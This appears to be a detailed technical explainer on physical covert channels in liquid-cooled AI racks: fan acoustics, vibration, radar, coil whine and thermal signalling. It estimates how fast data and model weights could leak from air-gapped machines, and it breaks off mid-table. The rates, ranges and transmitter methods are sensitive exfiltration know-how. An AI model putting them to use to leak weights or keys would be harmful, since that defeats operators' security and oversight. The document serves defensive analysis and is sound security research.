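# Liquid cooling, dense AI racks and physical covert channels

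## What is a physical covert channel, and how is a liquid-cooled rack built?

An air gap is the separation of a computer or network from every outside network. Operators of military, industrial and other sensitive systems rely on air gaps to keep data in, because malware on an isolated machine has no network connection for sending out stolen data. The machine still makes sound, vibrates, warms its surroundings, emits radio waves and magnetic fields, and draws a varying current from the power line. Malware that controls any of these effects can use it to send signals. Academic work on the problem goes back to the 1990s, according to *xLED* (2017), a paper on leaking data through router status lights. Most published demonstrations used desktop computers.

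Unlike those desktops, the machines that train and run large AI models now sit in racks that each draw 100 kW or more, and liquid carries away most or all of the heat that fans used to remove. No one appears to have published a test of a physical covert channel on such a rack. Conclusions about liquid cooling therefore rest on measurements from other machines and on physics that holds for any rack, and anything beyond those is conjecture.

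### Air gaps, covert channels and side channels

The trade publication TechTarget distinguishes three kinds of air gap: a system alone in its own environment, a system that shares a room or rack with others but not their network, and a "logical" gap that consists only of encryption and access rules. A logical gap is not strictly an air gap, because the network cable stays in place. The shared room is the difficult case for a data centre, because an isolated server may stand within a metre of a connected one.

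A covert channel is a path not intended for communication that a compromised device deliberately uses to send information. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *covert channel* in its glossary as an unauthorised channel "that enables two cooperating entities to transfer information" in breach of security policy. That definition covers only channels inside one system, such as those between two programs on the same computer. Research on air gaps extends the idea to separate machines. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) uses "air-gap covert channel" for any method that moves information between two physically separated systems or networks.

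A covert channel requires a cooperating transmitter, whereas a side channel is unintended leakage that an observer reads without the device's help. Someone who infers a computer's workload from its power draw is using a side channel. If malware varies the workload so that the power draw spells out a password, the power draw becomes a covert channel. The distinction matters for defence because a covert transmitter can repeat a message, choose when to send it and adapt to noise, while a side channel reveals only what the equipment happens to leak. TEMPEST, the US and NATO name for standards and measures against information-bearing emissions from equipment, is relevant to both, since a shield or filter weakens deliberate and accidental signals alike.

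Official guidance covers measuring covert channels as well as preventing them. The NIST control reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31* calls for organisations to analyse possible covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. The control is not in NIST's low, moderate or high baselines, so organisations choose whether to apply it.

### Transmitter, medium, receiver

An attack over a physical channel needs a compromised transmitter, a medium that carries the signal, and a receiver within range. The attacker must first get malware onto the isolated machine by another route, such as an infected update, a USB stick or a tampered part.

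Almost any component with a controllable physical effect can serve as the transmitter. *SmartAttack* (2025), which studies smartwatches as receivers, reviews examples in several media. In AirHopper, an isolated computer sends FM radio signals to a nearby mobile phone. LED-it-GO uses a hard drive's indicator light. BitWhisper varies a computer's temperature so that an adjacent computer's thermal sensors register the change, and it works in both directions. Other attacks use vibration, which an accelerometer in a nearby device picks up, or the processor's magnetic field. *PIXHELL Attack* adds electric channels such as PowerHammer, in which changes in voltage or current carry the data. Such a signal, which leaves the equipment along a cable, pipe or other conductor, is called a conducted emission. Sound can come from fans, loudspeakers or coil whine, which is the noise inductors, transformers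 and capacitors make when they vibrate as the current through them changes.

The receiver is often the hardest part to arrange. *SATAn* (2022), a study of radio signals from the cables that connect disk drives, considers a receiver hidden near the isolated computer or a laptop that an insider or visitor carries past it. BitWhisper needs neither, because its receiver is another compromised computer with built-in sensors. A data hall holds many computers with such sensors side by side, though an attacker would have to infect each one separately.

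Liquid cooling affects all three elements. It removes some transmitters, adds pipes and coolant as new media, and changes the background noise in which a receiver has to find the signal.

### Software-only transmitters and planted hardware

Published data rates for software-only attacks span about nine orders of magnitude, and the range is wider when purpose-built devices are included. A software-only transmitter is malware that signals using the machine's stock parts. Planted hardware is a transmitter or receiver that someone with physical or supply-chain access has hidden in the equipment or the building.

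*xLED* compares the software-only attacks known by 2017. Heat is the slowest medium, at 1 to 8 bits per hour. Computer fans transmit at 0.25 bit/s, hard-disk noise at 3 bit/s, and loudspeakers at less than 100 bit/s. Radio is faster, at 480 bit/s for AirHopper and 4,800 bit/s for an attack that transmits through the USB bus. For router lights, *xLED* gives 10 to 1,000 bit/s per light. An attacker with several transmitters can add their rates together if the receiver can tell them apart.

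The best collection of figures for purpose-built hardware is *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The title uses "side channels" in a broad sense that includes deliberate signalling. Purpose-built ultrasonic transducers have sent 800 kbit/s through 0.7 m of air and 180 kbit/s through 6 m. The faster rate is at least 8,000 times the loudspeaker figure in *xLED*, which was also through air. Lawry and colleagues reached 17.37 Mbit/s through 63.5 mm of steel in 2013. These communication experiments show what a medium can carry in good conditions, when the transmitter and receiver suit it. The steel tests, for example, used coupling gel on clean, flat surfaces. A hidden device inside a working server would probably do worse.

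The gap between the two classes is wide, but there are exceptions. MIRI also cites BitJabber, which transmits using only ordinary memory chips. It reached 300 kbit/s at very close range and 100 kbit/s through a 15 cm concrete wall. PowerHammer, another software-only attack, reached 1 kbit/s over the power line. A defender therefore cannot assume that an attacker without special hardware is limited to a few bits per second in every medium, although the published evidence does suggest that limit for sound and heat.

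Which class a defender should worry about depends on the attacker. An outside group that has infected a server through a software update can use only the server's own parts. MIRI instead considers an international agreement on AI under which inspectors monitor a data centre whose owner may be a state determined to cheat. That owner controls the building, buys the servers and can hide almost anything in them, so planted hardware is the obvious threat.

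### How much a channel can carry

Claude Shannon's theory of communication puts a ceiling on all of these rates. For a channel with flat background noise, the highest error-free rate is

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

where C is the capacity in bits per second and B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range that the signal occupies. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the signal's power divided by the power of the noise in the same range. The background level against which a receiver must detect the signal is the noise floor. Engineers often state SNR in decibels, a scale on which every 10 dB stands for a factor of ten in power: 30 dB means that the signal is a thousand times stronger than the noise, and −20 dB means that it is a hundred times weaker.

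Bandwidth limits how quickly the signal can change. A large piece of metal takes minutes to warm and cool, so a thermal channel has a bandwidth of a small fraction of a hertz, and a better thermometer won't make it fast. SNR limits how many distinct levels the receiver can tell apart at each change.

The two regimes of the formula respond differently to noise. In a band 1 kHz wide, a strong signal with an SNR of 30 dB has a capacity of about 9,970 bit/s, and ten more decibels of noise reduce it to about 6,660 bit/s, a loss of one third. A faint signal at −20 dB has a capacity of about 14.4 bit/s, so it is usable even though the noise is a hundred times stronger, but the same extra noise cuts its capacity to 1.4 bit/s, a loss of nine tenths. Making the room 10 dB quieter does little for a strong signal but multiplies the capacity of a faint one by about ten. Fan noise therefore helps the defender,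 even when the fans themselves are a possible transmitter.

A defender can also use the formula to find the highest SNR that keeps capacity at or below a chosen limit. For a limit of C in a band of width B, that SNR is 2^(C/B) − 1, so a wider band requires a lower SNR for the same limit. MIRI calculates that an SNR of about −22 dB limits a channel's capacity in bit/s to 1% of its bandwidth in Hz, and that about −62 dB limits a 1 GHz band to 1 kbit/s.

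Noise from a real rack varies with frequency because fans and power converters produce distinct tones, so an exact calculation would add up the capacity of many narrow frequency bands. C is also an upper limit, and published attacks usually run well below it because stock components are crude transmitters and the malware has to tolerate errors.

### What a given rate is worth

Whether a channel is dangerous depends on the size of the secret. A 256-bit encryption key is tiny compared with the weights of a language model, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model's value. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each has 560 billion bits of weights. Dividing the size of the secret by the channel's rate gives the transfer time, if the channel runs without errors or interruptions.

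| Rate | 256-bit key | 70-billion-parameter model, 8 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 4 minutes 16 seconds | about 17,700 years |
| 50 bit/s | 5.1 seconds | about 355 years |
| 5 kbit/s | 0.05 seconds | about 3.5 years |

The slowest channels in the literature are still fast enough to leak a 256-bit key. *xLED*'s comparison lists a fan channel at 0.25 bit/s, which would take about 17 minutes to send the key. A thermal channel at 8 bits per hour would take 32 hours. Malware on a server that runs for years has enough time for either.

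Model weights take much longer to leak than short secrets. MIRI uses the 5 kbit/s case to argue that a monitoring scheme can tolerate a few kilobits per second of leakage, which makes the defences much cheaper than preventing it entirely. The argument holds for weights of 560 billion bits and is stronger for larger models, since one with a trillion parameters would take about 51 years to leak at the same rate. A thief who accepted a copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter would halve these times. The argument does not apply to keys, passwords or short messages, which pass through a 5 kbit/s channel almost at once. It also fails if the attacker can reach higher rates. The 560 billion bits would take about 22 days at BitJabber's 300 kbit/s, and about 9 hours at the 17.37 Mbit/s that Lawry and colleagues sent through steel.

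### From the chip to the outdoor air

Nearly all the power a server draws becomes heat. In an air-cooled hall, fans inside each server pull air across finned heat sinks and blow it into the room (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*). Indoor cooling units pass the hot air over coils of cold water. The water flows to a chiller, in effect a very large refrigerator, and the heat leaves the building through a condenser or a cooling tower.

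This arrangement suited the 5 to 10 kW racks of the 2010s and the 15 to 20 kW racks typical of modern cloud computing, but it scales badly. A common rule of thumb is 165 to 170 cubic feet of air per minute for each kilowatt, so a 120 kW rack would need about 20,000 cubic feet per minute, or more than nine cubic metres per second. The reason to use liquid instead is that a litre of water-based coolant absorbs roughly 3,000 times as much heat per degree as a litre of air.

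In cold plate cooling, also called direct-to-chip cooling, liquid flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and does not touch the electronics. The chip designer NVIDIA uses it in its current rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the AI computation) and 36 general-purpose processors. Heat passes from each GPU through a metal lid and a thin layer of liquid metal into the cold plate. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), the channels in the plate are 100 micrometres apart, down from 150 in the previous generation. The finer spacing gives the coolant more surface to draw heat from.

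Coolant enters each compute tray, the flat drawer that holds the processors, through a quick-disconnect coupling at the rear left. An internal manifold, a branched pipe, distributes it to the cold plates and collects it again, and the warm liquid leaves at the rear right. Vertical manifolds connect the trays to the rack's supply and return pipes. The coolant is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, and NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* reports that it enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C.

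The pipes lead to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps, a heat exchanger and controls. Usually, the racks' coolant transfers its heat through the exchanger to a separate loop of building water, without mixing with it, and then returns to the racks. Chu and colleagues estimate that one CDU serves about ten GB200 racks, the generation introduced in 2024. A blueprint from the server maker Supermicro for 16 Vera Rubin racks specifies four CDUs of up to 1.8 MW each.

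The building loop can release its heat outdoors through dry coolers, which are large radiators with air passing over them. Water at 45°C is warmer than the outside air almost everywhere, so in favourable climates the chillers can stay off nearly all year. But NVIDIA cautions in its planning documents that a site in Arizona may need supplementary cooling for much of the year and full mechanical cooling in the hottest conditions. The same Supermicro blueprint includes cooling towers. Chu and colleagues report that most operators of previous-generation equipment still design for water at 20 to 30°C, even though the equipment accepts more than 40°C.

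The flow rate depends on the heat load. Coolant of this mixture absorbs about 4 kJ per litre for each degree it warms, so a rack that gives off 227 kW and warms its coolant by 10°C needs about 340 litres per minute. That is about 2.6 times the flow for a GB200 rack, which needs up to 130 litres per minute according to the server maker QCT. Chu and colleagues expect a slightly smaller increase, to between 2 and 2.5 times. Operators can reduce the flow by letting the coolant leave hotter.

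Many older halls have no suitable pipes for connecting a liquid-cooled rack to a building loop. There, a "sidecar" next to the rack uses a radiator and fans to move heat from the coolant into the room. A room with sidecars therefore has large fans even if the servers have none. QCT sells a sidecar for a single GB200 rack. Chu and colleagues expect liquid-to-air units to keep a meaningful share of the market for now, because operators can install them quickly.

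Immersion cooling submerges whole servers in an electrically insulating liquid, so every component that could transmit a covert signal is surrounded by liquid instead of air. In single-phase tanks, pumps circulate the liquid through a heat exchanger. In two-phase tanks, the liquid boils at the chips and condenses on a cooled surface above them.

### GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin

"Liquid-cooled" has meant different things in successive NVIDIA racks. In a hybrid-cooled rack, liquid cools the main chips, but other parts still depend on fans. In a fully liquid-cooled rack, liquid cools every component, so there are no fans for a fan-based covert channel to use.

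The GB200 NVL72 rack is cooled by both liquid and air, although Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described it as "exclusively" liquid-cooled. QCT states that each compute tray has a fan to cool the solid-state drives, the network cards, and a circuit board that holds smaller drives. Liquid removes 115 kW of the rack's heat, and air removes 17 kW.

Its successor, GB300, splits heat between liquid and air in much the same way. Lenovo reports that in its version, liquid removes 118 kW and air removes 18 kW. The liquid takes 90% of the heat from the compute trays and 100% from the trays that hold the switches between GPUs. Chu and colleagues give 85% for the compute trays in both generations, so the share depends on the source or the manufacturer's design. Eighteen kilowatts is about as much heat as an entire conventional cloud rack produces. By the rule of thumb above, removing it takes about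 3,000 cubic feet of air per minute, so a hall of GB300 racks still has the kind of fans that software-only attacks have used.

Vera Rubin eliminates the fans. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes a system in which liquid cools every chip and networking component, with "no fans anywhere in the system" and sealed front panels where earlier servers had perforated ones. This is the manufacturer's account, but the tray-by-tray analysis by Chu and colleagues agrees. The claim may not apply to every Rubin product. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a heat capture of "98+%" for a smaller server with eight Rubin GPUs, which leaves up to 2% of the heat to be removed by air.

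Rack power has also risen. Early in 2026, Chu and colleagues estimated 180 to 220 kW per Vera Rubin rack. NVIDIA's planning documents now use 227 kW, the thermal design power at the highest GPU setting, and Supermicro sizes its cooling for the same figure. Thermal design power is used to plan wiring and piping, and NVIDIA notes that it does not predict a workload's actual power draw. Operators can also choose a more efficient setting. Rack power is 20% higher at the highest setting than at the efficient one, which would put the efficient setting at about 190 kW.

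| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat to liquid | 115 kW | 118 kW | up to 227 kW |
| Heat to air, by fans | 17 kW | 18 kW | none |
| Total | 132 kW | 136 kW | up to 227 kW |
| Fans in compute trays | yes | yes | no |
| Figures from | QCT | Lenovo | NVIDIA |

Denser racks are on offer. A design that Supermicro sells for scientific computing fits 144 Rubin GPUs into one enclosure of 362 kW.

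Fully liquid-cooled racks are in service as of December 2026. Supermicro began shipping the Vera Rubin NVL72 in September, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). NVIDIA confirmed in its 17 November results that the system had shipped. The next day, TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* reported that the racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. The British company Nscale has also switched on its first Vera Rubin NVL72 servers, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*.

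Fanless racks are still a minority. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, while NVIDIA's total data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion. The fanless generation accounted for less than a fifth of that revenue, and data halls already contain several years of earlier purchases. A typical AI data centre will therefore hold hybrid-cooled racks, or a mixture of hybrid-cooled and fanless racks, for some time.

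### What liquid cooling removes, keeps and adds

Full liquid cooling removes the server fans, the finned heat sinks and the openings in the front panel from a rack. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin compute tray also has no internal cables or hoses. Hybrid cooling removes only the heat sinks on the main chips and part of the fan capacity.

A liquid-cooled rack still contains processors, memory, network cards and drives. It also still has power supplies and voltage regulators, whose inductors and capacitors produce coil whine, and power cables still leave the rack. Fans remain elsewhere in the building. NVIDIA's reference design, for example, keeps a separate, cooler loop for air handlers and for support equipment that still needs air cooling.

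Liquid cooling adds cold plates, manifolds, quick disconnects and coolant to the rack. According to NVIDIA, Vera Rubin also has a liquid-cooled busbar, the metal bar that distributes current to the trays, and 20 times more energy storage than before to steady the power supply. Outside the rack, liquid cooling adds the CDU's pumps and heat exchanger, and pipes that run from the servers to equipment shared by many racks. The cooling system also has its own electronics. QCT's unit for a single rack has up to three pumps, sensors for coolant level, pressure, temperature and leaks, and a control board that lets operators monitor pump and fan speeds.

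## Does removing the fans close the fan channels?

Removing the fans closes the fan channels inside a fully liquid-cooled rack, because it eliminates fan noise, vibration from unbalanced rotors and blade motion that radar could detect. Most data halls still contain other fans, though, and malware on a server can influence some of them far more easily than others.

### How a fan becomes a transmitter

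A fan makes its main tone as its blades sweep past fixed parts of the housing. Engineers call the pitch of this tone the blade pass frequency:

f = n × R / 60

where n is the number of blades, R is the speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and f is in hertz. A fan with seven blades produces a tone of about 117 Hz at 1,000 rpm and about 467 Hz at 4,000 rpm. Malware that changes the speed also changes the pitch, and a microphone can pick up the difference.

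A fan's sound power also rises with roughly the fifth power of its speed, so multiplying the speed by r adds about 50 log₁₀ r decibels. A 20% increase in speed adds about 4 dB, and doubling the speed adds about 15 dB. People can hear these changes, so an attacker risks being noticed in an office, but much less so in an unattended data hall.

Fans also shake whatever they stand on. No rotor is perfectly balanced, and the heavier side pulls on the bearings once per revolution. A fan turning at R rpm therefore vibrates at R/60 Hz, which is 50 Hz at 3,000 rpm.

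Software can usually set a fan's speed. On a desktop motherboard, one wire of the fan's connector reports the speed and another carries the command that sets it. A program with the right driver can override the automatic control. Fans inside power supplies are an exception because they generally follow their own internal controller. Blocking access to the fan commands does not fully close the channel, because malware can also make the processor work harder and heat up until the automatic control speeds up the fan. This method is slower but needs no special access to the fan.

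### Sound, vibration and radar

Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016), in *Fansmitter*, sent data from the fans of a Dell desktop to a Samsung phone in a computer lab with seven workstations, several network switches and a running air conditioner. The phone received 900 bits per hour at 1 m and 600 bits per hour at 4 m and 8 m. The fan ran above 4,000 rpm in the fastest and farthest tests. At lower, quieter speeds, the rate at 1 m was only about 180 bits per hour. Each test sent a pattern of eight bits, and the paper gives no error rates, so the results show that a phone can detect the signal but not how reliably it would receive a long message. The journal version of *Fansmitter* (Guri, Solewicz and Elovici, 2020) raised the maximum to 60 bits per minute for each fan, four times the best 2016 rate, over distances of 1 to 8 m.

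*GPU-FAN* (2022) applied the same idea to the fans on graphics cards. It reports that small amounts of data can reach a phone or laptop several metres away. Even hybrid-cooled AI racks lack this transmitter, because their GPUs have cold plates instead of fans.

*AiR-ViBeR* (Guri, 2020) used vibrations from a desktop computer's chassis fan to send data at 0.5 bit/s to a phone on the same table. The phone detected them with its accelerometer, which apps can read without asking the user for permission. Most tests at up to about 1.2 m had no errors, and the signal from one of the two computers could still be received at 1.6 m with an error rate of 2.7%. Reception depended heavily on the furniture. The phone could pick up the signal across two adjoining tables, but there was no clear signal at one spot on a neighbouring cabinet. The processor fan's signal was much weaker, and the phone had to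 be on the computer's case or within 5 cm of it.

The experiment also used added hardware, so it did not demonstrate a software-only attack. Guri controlled the fan with a Raspberry Pi, a small separate computer, inside the case and connected directly to the fan's control wire. Malware with access to the motherboard's fan control should be able to produce the same vibrations.

Unlike a desktop on a table, a server in a rack sits on metal rails in a heavy frame with many other fans, and there is no obvious place for a visitor to put a phone. Someone could plant an accelerometer on the frame, but the published measurements give no basis for estimating its range.

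The most capable fan channel uses radar rather than sound or vibration. In *SpiralSpy* (2022), Li, Chen and colleagues pointed a 24 GHz radar at a computer's fans and worked out their speed from the reflections. The radar weighs about 45 g and costs less than $100 to make. Ordinary fan control takes 10 to 20 seconds to settle at a new speed, but very small changes settle in about 0.3 seconds, so the team could send 2 bit/s per fan and 6 bit/s with three fans. Even from 8 m away, the radar identified fan speeds with over 99% accuracy. A 3,600-bit fingerprint image took 31 minutes to send with one fan and 11 minutes with three.

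Li and colleagues tested 71 components, including 20 graphics cards, 20 processor coolers and 20 small networked devices. They read a fan through a wall 20 cm thick, with the radar 70 cm from the target. The radar needs a path to the blades, which the ventilation openings in a case provide. Accuracy fell below 80% when the radar was more than 60 degrees to the side. Metal shielding blocks the radar, but a fan-cooled computer cannot run for long in a sealed metal box. A fully liquid-cooled rack can be sealed without interfering with its cooling.

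*Fansmitter*, *AiR-ViBeR* and *SpiralSpy* all report tests in laboratories, offices or similar rooms, but none in a working server room. Guri and colleagues expected their acoustic method to work on servers but warned that a noisier room would reduce the data rate. Li and colleagues identified a standard tool for controlling server fans, but their 71 components came from desktops and small devices. Noise would interfere less with their radar than with a microphone. The number of moving blades in the radar's beam would be a harder problem in a data hall, since the team never read more than three fans at once.

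### Liquid cooling as a countermeasure

Researchers have suggested liquid cooling as a defence since they first described these attacks. In 2016, Guri and colleagues wrote that water cooling or refrigeration could prevent fan noise, but considered it less practical for wide deployment. In 2020, Guri suggested the same defence against vibration and called it "costly and impractical on a large-scale". That was reasonable for offices full of desktop computers. AI data centres have since adopted liquid cooling on a large scale to remove heat, so any security benefit comes at no extra cost.

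Li and colleagues consider six countermeasures: a large exclusion zone, metal shielding, radio jamming, decoy fans, a lock on the fan controls and malware scans. They find practical drawbacks in each, and do not include liquid cooling. Their experiments also show that a liquid-cooled computer can still have a fan channel. The three-fan tests used a commercial liquid cooler for desktop processors, in which coolant carries heat to a radiator with three fans. The computer still controlled those fans, and the radar read their signal at the full 6 bit/s.

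Other countermeasures act on the fan speed. Guri ran a program that changed the speed at random moments, which raised the error rate of the vibration channel above 30%. Malware with deep enough access could switch such a program off. Running every fan at a constant speed would stop both direct and heat-driven signals, but it would use more energy and make more noise.

### Fan noise in a working data centre

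The best evidence from realistic conditions concerns a side channel. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies multi-tenant data centres, where customers rent space, power and cooling for their own servers. Operators often sell more power capacity than they have, because customers rarely all peak at once. A malicious customer could cause an overload by drawing more power when the others are already busy. It cannot see their power meters, but it can hide microphones on its own racks and listen to the other customers' fans.

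In a quiet lab, the fans of four Dell rack servers closely followed the servers' power draw. The recorded sound energy rose with the 6.8th power of the electrical power, somewhat more steeply than the fifth-power law predicts. When a server jumped from 230 to 845 W, the fans took about 60 seconds to respond, because they react to temperature and the components take time to warm up.

In a university data centre, the air conditioner was so loud that raising a 20-server rack from 2.8 to 4 kW hardly changed the total sound. However, most of the air conditioner's noise was at low frequencies. When Islam and colleagues filtered out everything below 200 Hz, the sound energy at 4 kW was about 1.7 times that at 2.8 kW, a difference of 2.3 dB. The fifth-power law would give nearly 8 dB in a silent room, so background noise hid much, but not all, of the change.

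The team then simulated a year of attacks by rearranging 24 hours of recordings from the room. The attacker detected 54% of the opportunities to cause an overload, and 48% of its attacks succeeded, far better than chance given that opportunities existed only 6.7% of the time. But the attack was easier in this room than it would be in a busy AI hall. Only one of the three victims was a real rack. The other two were loudspeakers playing recorded server noise, and most of the other servers in the room were idle, with their fans at minimum speed. The method also worked only within several metres.

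This is a side channel because the victims' servers contained no malware, and their fan speeds followed the workload. The attacker learned roughly how much power its neighbours were using, but not what was in their files.

The study is still relevant to covert channels because it shows that a microphone can detect changes in fan speed in a real server room, and that workload alone can cause them. Malware could in principle vary the workload to send data, without access to the fan controls. If each bit took a minute, in line with the lag in the lab, a 256-bit key would take more than four hours to send. No one appears to have tested such a channel in a data centre, so this rate is only an estimate.

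### Which fans remain

The table sorts the fans in a liquid-cooled hall by whether malware on an AI server could control them directly or influence them through heat. It assumes the malware has not spread to other equipment. The assessments are based on how such fans normally work, not on experiments, and a particular manufacturer's controls may differ. The malware cannot influence a fan that runs at constant speed, wherever the fan is located.

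| Fans | Direct control from the server? | Influence through heat? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trays in hybrid-cooled racks | Possible through the server's management controls | Yes, but mostly from parts without cold plates |
| Air-cooled power shelves | Unlikely | Yes, as the rack's power draw changes |
| Network racks | No | Very little |
| Storage racks | No | Some, through heavy reading and writing |
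| Liquid-to-air CDUs ("sidecars") | No, unless the malware reaches their controls | Strong, since one unit may serve one rack |
| Rear-door heat exchangers with fans | No, unless the malware reaches their controls | Yes, from the rack's air-cooled parts |
| Outdoor coolers | No, unless the malware reaches the building controls | Weak from one rack, stronger from many |

Hybrid-cooled racks still have fans in the server trays, and these are the closest match to the transmitter in the published attacks. Malware that gained control of the server's management functions might set the fan speed directly, at rates similar to those in the desktop experiments. Changing the fan speed by heating components would probably work less well than in an air-cooled server, because a burst of work on the GPUs mainly warms the coolant. An attacker would have to heat the drives, network cards and other air-cooled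 parts instead. Hybrid cooling should also weaken the side channel that Islam and colleagues found, because fan noise follows the server's total power less closely. The size of this effect depends on which temperature sensors the fan control uses.

Power shelves convert the incoming supply for the whole rack and give off more heat as the rack draws more power. Heavy GPU work would therefore warm them even though the GPUs have cold plates. If a shelf has fans, their speed could still reveal the total workload.

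Sidecars can restore the link between GPU work and fan speed. As the GPUs warm the coolant, the sidecar's controls normally speed up the fans to keep the temperature steady. If the fans sped up in proportion to the heat, a 20% increase in the rack's heat output would make them about 4 dB louder. A sidecar's large fans turn slowly, though, so their tone falls in the range where Islam and colleagues found the most background noise. A six-blade fan at 600 rpm, for instance, has its main tone at 60 Hz. The desktop cooler in *SpiralSpy* had the same basic layout as a sidecar, but software set its fan speed directly. A sidecar responds more slowly because the coolant has to warm up first. Malware that reached the sidecar's controls could avoid this delay, and the same controls usually run its pumps.

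A rear-door heat exchanger is a radiator in the back door of a rack that cools the air leaving the servers. Some have no fans and rely on the server fans to move air, so they add no transmitter. Others have fans that respond to the temperature or flow of the exhaust air. In a hybrid-cooled rack, that air carries only the heat that the cold plates do not remove.

Network switches and storage servers often remain air-cooled in separate racks. Malware on an AI server cannot normally control their fans. It could try to heat a switch by sending it traffic, but a switch's power draw usually changes little with traffic. Heavy use of a storage system may warm its drives and processors more. If the malware spreads to a storage server, it can use that server's fans to transmit, as in the desktop attacks. The air gap does not prevent this spread, because both machines are on the same isolated network.

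Outdoor coolers collect heat from many racks, so one rack has little effect on them. In a building that gives off 20 MW, a 227 kW rack supplies about 1.1% of the heat. Even if switching it on raised the fan speed by 1.1%, the noise would increase by only about 0.25 dB, and changes in the weather or in other workloads could easily hide that. Malware that controlled a large share of the building's racks could cause a much bigger change. The outdoor fans would then be the only fans that could signal to a receiver outside the building, although the water in the pipes would slow each change.

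## Does a quieter room make other electronic sounds easier to hear?

Power supplies and voltage regulators emit a faint, high-pitched noise that changes with the workload, and malware can use it to send data. Liquid cooling leaves these parts in the rack. Fan noise may have been hiding their sound, so removing the fans could make it easier to pick up. The size of this effect depends on how much of the noise between about 8 and 20 kHz came from the fans, which published sound levels do not show.

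### How electronic parts make sound

Coil whine has two main causes. In a coil or transformer, the current creates a magnetic field that pushes and pulls on the windings and core. The force grows with the square of the current, so the parts vibrate when the current varies. Many ceramic capacitors also flex slightly when the voltage across them changes. Their solder joints pass the movement to the circuit board, which radiates more sound because its surface is larger.

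A processor's power draw depends on its workload, and the voltage regulator beside it adjusts the current to hold the voltage steady. A change in workload therefore alters the magnetic forces and the capacitor voltages. Computer power supplies normally switch current on and off at least 20,000 times a second, which is too fast for people to hear, but a workload that rises and falls a few thousand times a second adds an audible tone.

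Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013), in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, found that the strongest useful signals came from around the processor's voltage regulator. The signal continued when they disabled the fan, hard disk and loudspeaker. A sheet of cork in front of the microphone almost eliminated the signal, so the microphone was picking up sound and not radio interference. On one old desktop board, they chilled a bank of capacitors one at a time with freezing spray, and only one of them clearly affected the sound. That capacitor was bulging with age, and older machines generally leaked more.

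Their attack used the sound of a laptop decrypting messages as a side channel. They emailed specially prepared encrypted messages to the laptop, which decrypted them automatically. Each message made the sound depend on one bit of the secret key, and the team worked out the bits in order. Recovering a full 4,096-bit key took less than an hour, with a phone 30 cm away or a microphone in a parabolic dish 4 m away. The developers of GnuPG, the encryption program, changed their code to stop this attack.

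Malware can turn the same sound into a covert channel. Genkin and colleagues note that LeMay and Tan described one in 2006. *SmartAttack* lists another, Ultrannel, which uses ultrasound from capacitors.

### The POWER-SUPPLaY experiment

*POWER-SUPPLaY* (Guri, 2020) gives the most detailed measurements. A program varied the processor's workload so that the power supply gave off chosen tones, and a Samsung Galaxy S7 phone recorded them. The program needed no loudspeaker or special permissions, so removing audio hardware or locking the fan controls would not stop it.

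Guri first measured the sound of six machines from 20 cm away and then tested data transmission on three of them.

| Machine | Best band | SNR at 20 cm | Error-free transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Lenovo desktop | 1.8–24 kHz | 30–40 dB | 50 bit/s at 60 cm, 20 bit/s at 2 m |
| First desktop | 2.3–22 kHz | 30–35 dB | 60 bit/s at 60 cm, 10 bit/s at 2.2 m |
| Second desktop | 2.2–22 kHz | 30–35 dB | not tested |
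| Third desktop | 5.5–6.2 and 8.3–9 kHz | 20–30 dB | not tested |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | 3.1–24 kHz | 20–30 dB | 40 bit/s at 60 cm, 20 bit/s at 80 cm |
| IBM server | 8–17 kHz | 10–20 dB | not tested |

The 24 kHz limits are doubtful because the phone sampled the sound 44,100 times a second, which is too slow to record anything above about 22 kHz.

The paper's abstract gives a range of 5 m at 50 bit/s, but its conclusion gives 2.5 m at the same rate. The results support 50 bit/s only up to 1 m, where the small desktop had an error rate of 10%. The longest range was 6 m, at 5 bit/s with 1.2% errors, on a fourth desktop missing from the paper's list of hardware. That rate would still send a 256-bit key in under a minute.

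Lowering the bit rate can extend the range because each bit lasts longer and gives the receiver more sound energy. Guri measured the SNR with a one-second tone. At 30 bit/s, each bit lasts a thirtieth of a second and delivers about 15 dB less energy than that tone. This probably explains why the first desktop's tone still had an SNR of 22 dB at 2.5 m, although its results at 30 bit/s stop at 1 m. On the same desktop, the SNR also rose from 15 dB with one core active to 27 dB with eight, counting the virtual cores that the processor presents to software.

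The server is the machine most like an AI rack, and it had the weakest signal. Guri continued with three machines that had stronger signals, so the paper gives no data rate for any server. It also does not show why the server did badly. The server's fans may have raised the noise floor between 8 and 17 kHz, in which case removing them could bring its results closer to those of the desktops. Or its two 750 W power supplies may have made less sound, because of their design or because the processors drew only a small part of the supplies' capacity. In that case, removing the fans would help the attacker much less. Recording the same server with its fans briefly stopped would have helped separate these explanations.

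### What a lower noise floor is worth

Suppose that removing the fans lowers the noise by 20 dB in the signal's own band, and that the signal itself does not change. The SNR then rises by 20 dB. Shannon's formula gives the effect on a channel 1 kHz wide:

| SNR before | SNR after | Capacity before | Capacity after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
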